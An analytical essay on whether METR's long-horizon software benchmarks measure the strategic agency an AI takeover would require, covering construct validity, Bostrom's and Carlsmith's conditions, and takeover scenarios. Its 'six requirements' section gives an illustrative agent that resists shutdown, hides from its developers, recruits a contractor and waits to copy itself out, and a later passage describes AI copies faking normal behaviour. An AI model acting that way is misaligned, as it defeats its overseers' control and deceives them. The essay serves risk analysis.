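# Do Long-Horizon Task Benchmarks Measure the Strategic Agency Needed for an AI Takeover?

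## The argument from slower scaling and the terms it uses

A long-horizon task benchmark tests AI systems on work that would take a skilled person hours or more. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and plots the length of task each model can manage against the model's release date. That length has risen steeply. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the chart as a sign that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of an approaching catastrophe, but it measures neither how many jobs AI can displace nor how likely an AI takeover is.

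A takeover here means AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will. Arguments about takeover concern something broader than programming tasks, namely strategic agency: choosing and pursuing an open-ended aim over a long time, under uncertainty, among other agents who respond. Whether the benchmarks track that ability matters to anyone who uses them as an early warning. It matters just as much to a hopeful argument that leans on the same curves. "Scaling" in the name of this argument means the improvement that comes as developers train larger models with more computing power, and the claim is that dangerous abilities scale more slowly than moral ones:

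1. Language models already judge everyday moral cases well.
2. Long-horizon benchmarks measure the agency that makes AI dangerous.
3. Scores on these benchmarks have risen later, or more slowly, than scores on tests of moral judgment.

Therefore, moral understanding arrives before dangerous agency.

If the conclusion holds, AI systems will for a time know what people would object to but be unable to override them, and developers could use that time. Moral understanding here means only the ability to recognise and reason about what people hold to be right or wrong, which a competent swindler also has.

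The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is the main subject of what follows. A separate test of the conclusion comes near the end. If long-horizon benchmarks measure something other than dangerous agency, premise 3 compares moral judgment with that instead of dangerous agency, and the order of the two curves doesn't show whether the danger or the safeguard comes first. METR treats the link between benchmarks and dangerous agency as unresolved. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to develop better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control and to "better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities".

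### Agents, benchmarks and time horizons

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result and issues the next command. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe agentic capabilities as the ability to plan, use tools and work autonomously toward goals over extended periods. This is close to strategic agency, but it doesn't specify where the goals come from. In a benchmark, the instructions supply the goals, so the agent mostly needs execution skill, the ability to carry out a specified task to a known standard without losing track or making a fatal error.

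A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks pose questions and compare the answers with a key. An agent benchmark instead puts the agent into a working environment, such as a computer with a faulty program on it, and scores what the agent achieves after many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on how much text the model may produce. Reviewers then look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent obtained the score without doing the work.

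The time horizon summarizes these results as a single length of time. Task length is measured by how long a person needs, so if a person needs five minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, that is a five-minute task however long a machine takes. A system with a 50% time horizon of five minutes has an estimated 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures across tasks of many lengths. The result depends heavily on the kind of task. In one note, a main author on METR's original time-horizon paper put the real-world coffee-making horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only about two minutes, and gave a horizon of nearly five hours for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's own tasks.

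A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR states explicitly that it does not mean the agent can work alone for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might get through five hours' worth of human work in an hour or so. Conversely, a program can run unattended for a week and have a very short horizon if all it does is repeat something simple. The misreading matters for takeover arguments because it assumes persistence, which is one of the things in dispute.

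Combining many small tasks does not lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its main example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. That requires a kind of coherence over time, which is the best reason to think the benchmark measures part of what a strategist needs.

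METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. At greater lengths, the meaning becomes unclear. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI matches a person who reports to a manager throughout those three years, or a person who does the whole job independently. According to METR's note, there is no right answer, because the suite has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a human. Takeover arguments concern projects that last about three years and involve many people.

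The scale is also a problem for premise 3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time added hardly any difficulty. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So whether a model's horizon is "rising slowly" depends partly on where the model is on the scale. There is no agreed way to convert a score on a moral test, typically a percentage of approved answers, into hours.

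### Construct validity

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The construct is the underlying trait or ability, which nobody can observe directly. The question here is whether a long-horizon benchmark measures the ability that the argument depends on.

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gives the classic account. In one of its examples, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures have a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have none.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety goes further, because the test might instead measure academic ambition, and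 ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale, at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Together, these results make anxiety look like a good explanation and ambition a poor one, though no single result would have been enough to decide between them.

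Researchers need this indirect method, on their account, whenever no outside criterion is fully adequate. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks is interested only in how well they will do the job, and can later check the scores against their performance. Researchers can't check tests of dangerous strategic agency this way, because there have been no AI takeovers to compare the scores with, and evidence from the first one would come too late to be useful.

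A test can still be good without resembling what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. A column of mercury does not look like heat, but people first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, which it then outperformed. An objection to the benchmarks therefore has to show that the evidence connecting debugging a program to gaining power over a country is weak, not just that the two look different. There are four places to look for such a weakness.

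A benchmark's tasks may not cover the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of mathematics questions borrowed from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will cope with larger ones. For agents, the corresponding worry is that the tasks are too tidy. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) observes that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In real workplaces, the goal may shift and people may disagree about whether the job went well. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, contrasts such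 tasks with getting a shelf installed. The carpentry is the smallest part of that job, because somebody also has to decide where the shelf goes, choose a design that suits the room, hire a contractor, agree on a price and check the result.

Tests of one ability should rank models in much the same order, and should agree less closely with tests of a different ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Among benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, those with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. One widely reported test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues included only tests with a single question and a single reply, so their result may not carry over to agents. If it did,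 a general ability that raises every score might well raise strategic agency along with software skill, which would support premise 2. But it could also raise moral judgment, and premise 3 needs those curves to diverge.

METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account that relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.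 If the account is accurate, rapid gains on checkable work have so far been a poor predictor of judgment, at least in these tasks.

Finally, a benchmark score can rise without the ability it is meant to measure. By 2018, language models exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls, were still useless for most tasks. Today the most likely cause is training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for the successful ones, which works best where a computer can check success. METR's note concedes that any automatically gradable task can double as a training exercise, and that developers train their models extensively on such exercises. A benchmark of automatically gradable tasks may therefore sample the work that training has improved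 most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress but similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

Benchmark designers have often not addressed these questions. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity. METR has been more open than most about the limits of its tasks, but the tasks still have those limits.

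### Overstating strategic agency and missing it

A benchmark with weak construct validity can mislead in two ways, and they have opposite consequences for the argument.

The score can overstate strategic agency, in which case the ability grows with the score but lags behind it, and danger comes later than the curve suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes this kind of case from company records. He calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 80% is a demanding standard. At a success rate near 50%, OpenAI's models can handle much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate on tasks of two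 to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. If Naam is right, though, his criticism strengthens the hopeful argument, because dangerous agency is further off than premise 3 assumes and moral understanding has more time to develop.

The benchmark can also measure an ability whose growth has no fixed relation to the growth of strategic agency. An AI system could then become dangerous earlier or later than the curve suggests. Horizons do differ between kinds of work. METR reports that they are fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times lower for computer work that depends on vision. The visual ability lags behind in this case, but nothing in the method guarantees that strategic agency will lag too. An AI system could be mediocre at long programming projects and very good at winning allies or hiding what it is doing, and its software horizon would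 not show this.

Leaving other agents out of a benchmark can make it overstate or understate what AI systems can do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents, and that coordinating or competing with them would probably make tasks harder. If AI systems handle other agents badly, the benchmark overstates their ability, and the conclusion that moral understanding will come first still stands. If they handle other agents well, the benchmark understates their ability, and slow progress on software tasks is no evidence for that conclusion.

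## What takeover scenarios require of an AI system

Whether a benchmark's lack of opponents matters depends on what an AI system would have to do to take over. Much of the vocabulary for discussing takeover scenarios comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Carlsmith's conditions

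Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system seize control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification (the system improves its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. A takeover would require both at once, unlike building a cathedral, which takes decades but has no opponent, or playing a game of chess, which is over in an afternoon.

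Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI system that negotiated better than any living diplomat might still fall short. His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI system that helps to improve itself. Then the system becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps develops the superpowers it lacks. Next, it makes a robust long-term plan in secret, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly and perhaps kills people at the outset to remove opposition.

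He also argues that modest abilities, including ordinary human intelligence, would be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is patient, careful about existential risks and internally coordinated, and it has no opponents. The same abilities may not be nearly enough for an agent that lacks these advantages.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks for less. He describes systems that meet three conditions:

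- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: the system uses models of the world to work out plans that serve its objectives, and then carries the plans out.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

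The capability condition requires only "some set" of capabilities, so an AI system that is brilliant at hacking and engineering could satisfy it while being poor at politics. Several smaller systems could also satisfy it together.

Carlsmith's example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't choosing its output to promote an objective. He does not require the planning to be ongoing or open-ended, so a system that plans only after someone gives it a task still counts. His condition is therefore weaker than strategic agency, and an agent working through one of METR's programming tasks could meet it.

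He suggests that a strategically aware system's models should let it predict, roughly as well as people could, what would follow if it gained more computing power or resisted being switched off. The system must also use these models when it plans. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is an agentic planner by his standard, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets a narrower precondition, that some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system could know both without understanding political institutions such as parliaments.

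Carlsmith says he leans towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. A system might meet all three conditions and still threaten nobody. So even if a benchmark measured his conditions perfectly, a high score would not prove that a system poses a takeover threat.

He distinguishes power-seeking from an ordinary accident more clearly. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, and they would change their methods when it changed its own.

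### Six requirements

Words like "strategizing" are too broad to compare with a benchmark task. The list below is a synthesis of Bostrom and Carlsmith, neither of whom gives it in this form. As an illustration, suppose that an agent aims to make itself impossible to switch off, and that its developers would object if they knew.

1. Setting its own subgoals. Bostrom's distant goals need intermediate steps, and Carlsmith's planners have to find them. The agent works out that it first needs a server outside the company, although nobody has asked for one.
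2. Modelling and influencing others. Both authors list persuasion and manipulation. The agent guesses that a contractor with debts will rent the server in his own name and ask few questions.
3. Gathering and budgeting resources. This draws on Bostrom's hacking and economic productivity. The agent earns $40,000 by trading, and has to divide it between computing power and the contractor's next payment.
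4. Judging well when feedback is slow or unclear. Any distant goal creates this problem. The agent spends a year helping a friendly official's career without knowing whether the official will ever be useful.
5. Avoiding irreversible errors under opposition. This comes from Bostrom's secret phase and from Carlsmith's point about adversaries. The agent finds a way to copy itself out that would work nine times in ten, and it waits, because a failure would start an investigation.
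6. Staying coherent over long periods. A long-term plan needs an agent that keeps to it. The agent tells the contractor the same story in the twentieth month as in the first, although its developers have restarted it many times in between.

These requirements overlap, and a system can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Modelling others also overlaps with moral understanding, since an agent must know what people would object to in order to hide it.

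### Four routes to takeover

The system that starts a takeover need not meet all six requirements, because people or other AI systems may do some of the work.

Bostrom's single system has the least help and must outmanoeuvre humanity, so it needs everything on the list, and more of it than its opponents have. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He argues that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, without a comparable gain in power, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If these objections are right, a general rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence that a single system could take over, because the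 system would need the particular abilities that turn intelligence into power.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route to takeover, through AI research. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to speed up the development of better ones. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talk about an AI takeover without working through what it would look like. In early 2026 in the story, a system called Agent-1 helps OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster, but it is bad at even simple long-horizon tasks, such as beating video games it hasn't played before. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

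On the podcast of Lawfare, a law and security outlet, Lifland said the next step is a "superhuman coder", which would be as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper, and would significantly raise research productivity. According to a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Agent-1's successors let OpenBrain automate most of its research in 2027 and progress ten times faster. The company then creates a superhuman AI researcher, which leads to a misaligned superintelligence, a system that is far more capable than people and has aims its developers did not intend. How much AI has sped up real AI research is a separate, empirical question.

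The early systems on this route need hardly any strategic agency, because their managers set the agenda, pay for the computers, correct mistakes and want the work to succeed. Only the successor has to overcome opposition. Long-horizon software benchmarks measure a skill this route needs, since writing and testing programs is a large part of AI research. They could give early warning of faster research without measuring strategic agency. This route weakens the hopeful argument about moral understanding, because a developer could use a system that understands morality well but strategizes badly to build a capable strategist soon afterwards.

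Many copies of an AI system could also work together. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) assumes, as a simplified example, that around 2036 someone builds an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky leaves aside why the copies would turn against people and asks only whether they could win if they did. They would need to coordinate, and they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without anyone switching them off.

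Finally, people could lose control without any plan to take it from them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning helps people pursue goals they can measure much more than goals they care about. In his scenario, police forces reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. For a while, people notice and fix the measures. Later, the system becomes too complex for people to understand, and the fixes depend on more trial and error aimed at another measurable goal. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano accepts that people could reasonably disagree about whether the resulting goals are much worse than those of a public company's shareholders, so this scenario fits the definition of a takeover only loosely.

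The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to a takeover in the usual sense. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so brings them more of it. They could stop behaving well once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or after a natural disaster. The systems don't need a shared plan, but they need to recognise when their incentives have changed. The last column of the table covers only the gradual loss described in the first half of the essay. All the entries in the table are judgements about the scenarios, not measurements.

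| Requirement | Single system | Automated research | Many copies | Gradual loss without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting its own subgoals | Throughout | Limited at first, because managers set the agenda; full for the successor | Needed, though copies can divide the work | Hardly, because people and markets set the targets |
| Modelling and influencing others | Better than its opponents | Mainly the successor | To recruit allies and to coordinate copies | Only narrow persuasion that raises a measured score |
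| Gathering and budgeting resources | Must acquire them | The company supplies them at first | Must secure property that is safe from shutdown | People hand them over |
| Judging with slow or unclear feedback | High | Moderate for choosing research directions; high for the successor | High for the common plan, lower for most copies | Low; poor judgement here is part of the problem |
| Avoiding irreversible errors under opposition | High | Low at first; high for the successor | High until a headquarters is secure | Low while nobody organises resistance |
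| Staying coherent over long periods | For the whole plan | For the length of a research project at first | Across copies as well as over time | Low; institutions supply the continuity |

Gradual loss of human control depends mostly on AI systems' skill at achieving goals that a computer can check, which the common benchmarks measure. These benchmarks can't show how much authority people will give to systems with that skill.

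### Can numbers and technical skill replace strategy?

The table suggests that a takeover might not need a strategic genius. Karnofsky argues that even without superintelligence, AI systems with human-like skills would threaten civilization if they were about as numerous as humans and sought to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's remarks on human power also support this view. He notes that the most powerful human actors are countries, companies and other groups equipped with technology, rather than unaided individuals.

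Speed could also help. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most hundreds of times a second, and computer chips, which run through about two billion cycles a second. This compares components, so it doesn't mean that an AI system thinks millions of times faster than a person. But even a system that is only somewhat faster could study many more options before its opponents had agreed on one.

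An AI system could also learn from failed attempts instead of understanding people in advance. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice could build a good model of Bob, or could try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. With enough attempts, trial and error could replace some of the insight that a human campaigner relies on.

A system could also use the skills it has to gain others. The discussion of *Superintelligence 8* on the forum LessWrong suggests that a system could make a lot of money by hacking, then use that money and ordinary social skill to get human AI researchers to supply the abilities it lacks. *AI 2027* describes a more direct route, in which a system uses its technical skill to produce a successor that is better at everything else.

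Trial and error is less useful in the later steps of a takeover, which meet organised opposition. It works on voters because there are millions of them and one failure does little harm, but it works much less well on the only general who controls a base, especially if the general reports the first attempt. Karnofsky recognises that if the copies' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. In his scenario, the copies therefore recruit allies, fake evidence that they are working normally and wait, like rebels who don't attack until they have a real chance of winning. Such rebels need good judgement about people and timing, even if none of them is a genius.

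Adding workers doesn't help equally with every task either. A thousand people can divide METR's thousand math problems among themselves, but a thousand negotiators can't finish one peace treaty a thousand times faster, and one careless negotiator might spoil the others' work. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, contrasts finding the prime factors of an enormous number, which is hard because of the computation, with persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, which is hard because of the person. Computing power helps far more with the factoring.

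Opponents can also change the rules. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about an AI system so good at trading that it acquires a large share of the world's wealth. Another answers that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance, and that buyers would then have to appear in person and sign on paper. Governments might not act that fast, but skill at electronic trading is of little use once electronic trading has stopped. An ordinary benchmark has fixed rules, so it does not test how an agent copes when opponents change them.

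*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post that describes itself as a non-specialist view, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year. It also doubts that so many would be broadly useful outside certain sectors. But it still calls Karnofsky's conclusions plausible, and argues that they don't depend much on there being so many copies.

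Karnofsky's argument refutes the claim that only a superhuman strategist could take over. It does not show that technical skill is enough, because he assumes that every AI copy can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do, including choosing allies, negotiating and deciding when to wait. His argument does not cover the different threat posed by a hundred million excellent programmers who couldn't tell an ally from an informer.

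The best remaining argument that technical skill alone could be enough for a takeover is that a system without strategic ability could build one that has it. Whether it could depends on how AI systems would acquire that ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute Agent-1's talent for AI research partly to the ease of giving automatic feedback on code, and few political decisions come with feedback like that. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, expects training on long tasks to need much more computing power. Such training also takes more real-world time, which limits how much data developers can gather. A commenter on his post disagrees, expecting systems that are very good at all tasks of about half an hour to generalise quickly to much longer ones with a bit more scaling and tuning. Both views are intuitions, not experimental results, but if the commenter is right, programming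 skill could lead to strategic agency within a few rounds of research.

The opposition might also be weaker than it looks today. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems in high-level decisions, robots and perhaps military drones because it is profitable. A system that already operates the drones needs less cunning to gain control of them. Carlsmith likewise notes that the skills that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology change. A takeover therefore requires less strategic agency as people hand over more control.

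### METR's remark about a one-month horizon

METR's original paper on time horizons links its measure to catastrophic risk. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give mid-2029 as their central estimate for when AI systems will reach a 50% horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours. They consider 2027 or even late 2026 possible if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continues. In the paper's current version, they write that they "cannot rule out" that a system capable of one-month tasks "could be transformative for our society, potentially including the ability for catastrophic harm". *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes one month as the horizon that METR suggests catastrophic harm may require. METR's own wording is more cautious, since it leaves the possibility open without setting a threshold.

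Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a one-month horizon. The first is Ngo's idea of a "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. In Ngo's account, a one-month AGI would be better than most experts at founding a startup, supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees start to complete their onboarding and produce economic value after about a month. An AI system with a one-month horizon might therefore pick up the background knowledge of a job as a new employee does.

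A footnote limits the first reason by specifying that the forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks, "not 1-month AGI". Kwa and colleagues still think that past correlations between areas of AI performance make broader ability likely enough to mention. Extending the forecast to Ngo's startup founder requires assuming that these correlations will hold for work that METR did not test.

Tasks of the same length can also be very different. A commenter on Ngo's post gives two examples, neither of which involves an opponent. The commenter expects AI systems to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, but doubts that language models will ever do a month of original research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Ngo replies that a summary as good as an expert's month of work would also be hard, and that AI systems will become able to do different one-month tasks closer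 together in time than one would otherwise expect.

Even Ngo's one-month AGI would be far from Bostrom's single system. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year, while a one-month AGI only has to beat individual experts. "Catastrophic harm" is also broader than takeover. In their introduction, Kwa and colleagues mention the autonomous development of biological and chemical weapons as well as AI systems that copy themselves outside human control. A system could help make a weapon that kills millions of people without gaining power over anyone.

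Kwa and colleagues do not name a route to catastrophe, but their remark applies to systems with "even" 50% reliability. Suppose a takeover plan has five one-month steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and any failure exposes the plan. The whole plan then works about 3% of the time. If a company instead gives the same system five independent attempts at one research problem, and its staff can recognise a good answer, at least one attempt succeeds about 97% of the time. The remark therefore makes most sense for automated research, where a failed attempt does little harm and the employer wants the system to succeed. It also fits many copies doing ordinary paid work, at least until they have to act against their owners. For a single system with determined opponents, a 50% horizon leaves out the main difficulty, which is that one failure may end the plan.

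## How software time horizons are measured and what their tasks leave out

To measure a time horizon, METR collects tasks, times people on them, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the human time. METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defends using human time on the ground that it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Choices at each stage affect how much a horizon can show about an agent that has to overcome opposition.

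### Tasks and human times

The tasks come from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains longer jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench consists of a few machine-learning research problems, each about a day's work for an expert. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228. Of these, 31 should take people eight hours or more.

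Nguyen and Fithian, in their statistical re-analysis of METR's data, give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical task instructions. The very short SWAA tasks help METR place old, weak models on the scale. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on the limits of the method, considers them lower in quality than some existing easy benchmarks. He adds that it hardly matters to the trend whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

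Kwa also explains that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, and he acknowledges that this could bias the selection. Such a suite samples areas where its designers already expect progress, so it would probably leave out an ability that nobody expected AI systems to gain soon, even a dangerous one.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person took one hour and another took four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours and the ordinary average would be two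 and a half. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across METR's tasks.

The human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much such gaps matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. Apart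 from that possibility, the growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

The need for human times also limits which tasks the suite can contain. METR has to find people who can finish a task in a paid session, and a program has to be able to tell whether they succeeded. METR therefore could not measure a human time for a task like winning over a hostile government.

### From agent runs to a horizon

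METR calls the software around the model a scaffold. It chooses one using a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability before starting the six runs per task. The scaffold can affect the result. When METR compared its old testing software with the new, two of the five models did significantly better with the old. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new.

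METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

success probability = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter, and doubling a task's length makes it harder by the same amount whether it goes from one minute to two or from one day to two.

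Suppose a model has *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. For the 80% horizon, σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings below four hours, which is about 48 minutes.

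The same formula would give this model a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length. The lack of 99% measurements matters most for plans that one mistake would expose. Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Improving on very hard tasks can flatten the whole curve and so shorten a model's 80% horizon.

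A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a calculation that treated the runs as independent.

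Because of this clustering, a company that uses AI systems for research gains less from retrying than it would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time. If the problem comes from a set like GPT-5's, and the model has a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed third, that figure falls to about 66%, because retrying doesn't help with problems on which the model always fails. An agent with a secret plan might benefit from the same clustering, because it could build the plan out of steps that it performs reliably. It would have to know which steps those are, and METR's horizon does not measure that kind of self-knowledge.

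### The trend up to November 2026

METR's January 2026 figures for five leading models show both the growth and the uncertainty. METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, so its later values differ somewhat.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
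| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The upper limit of the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the lower limit. METR's earlier estimate for the same model was 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

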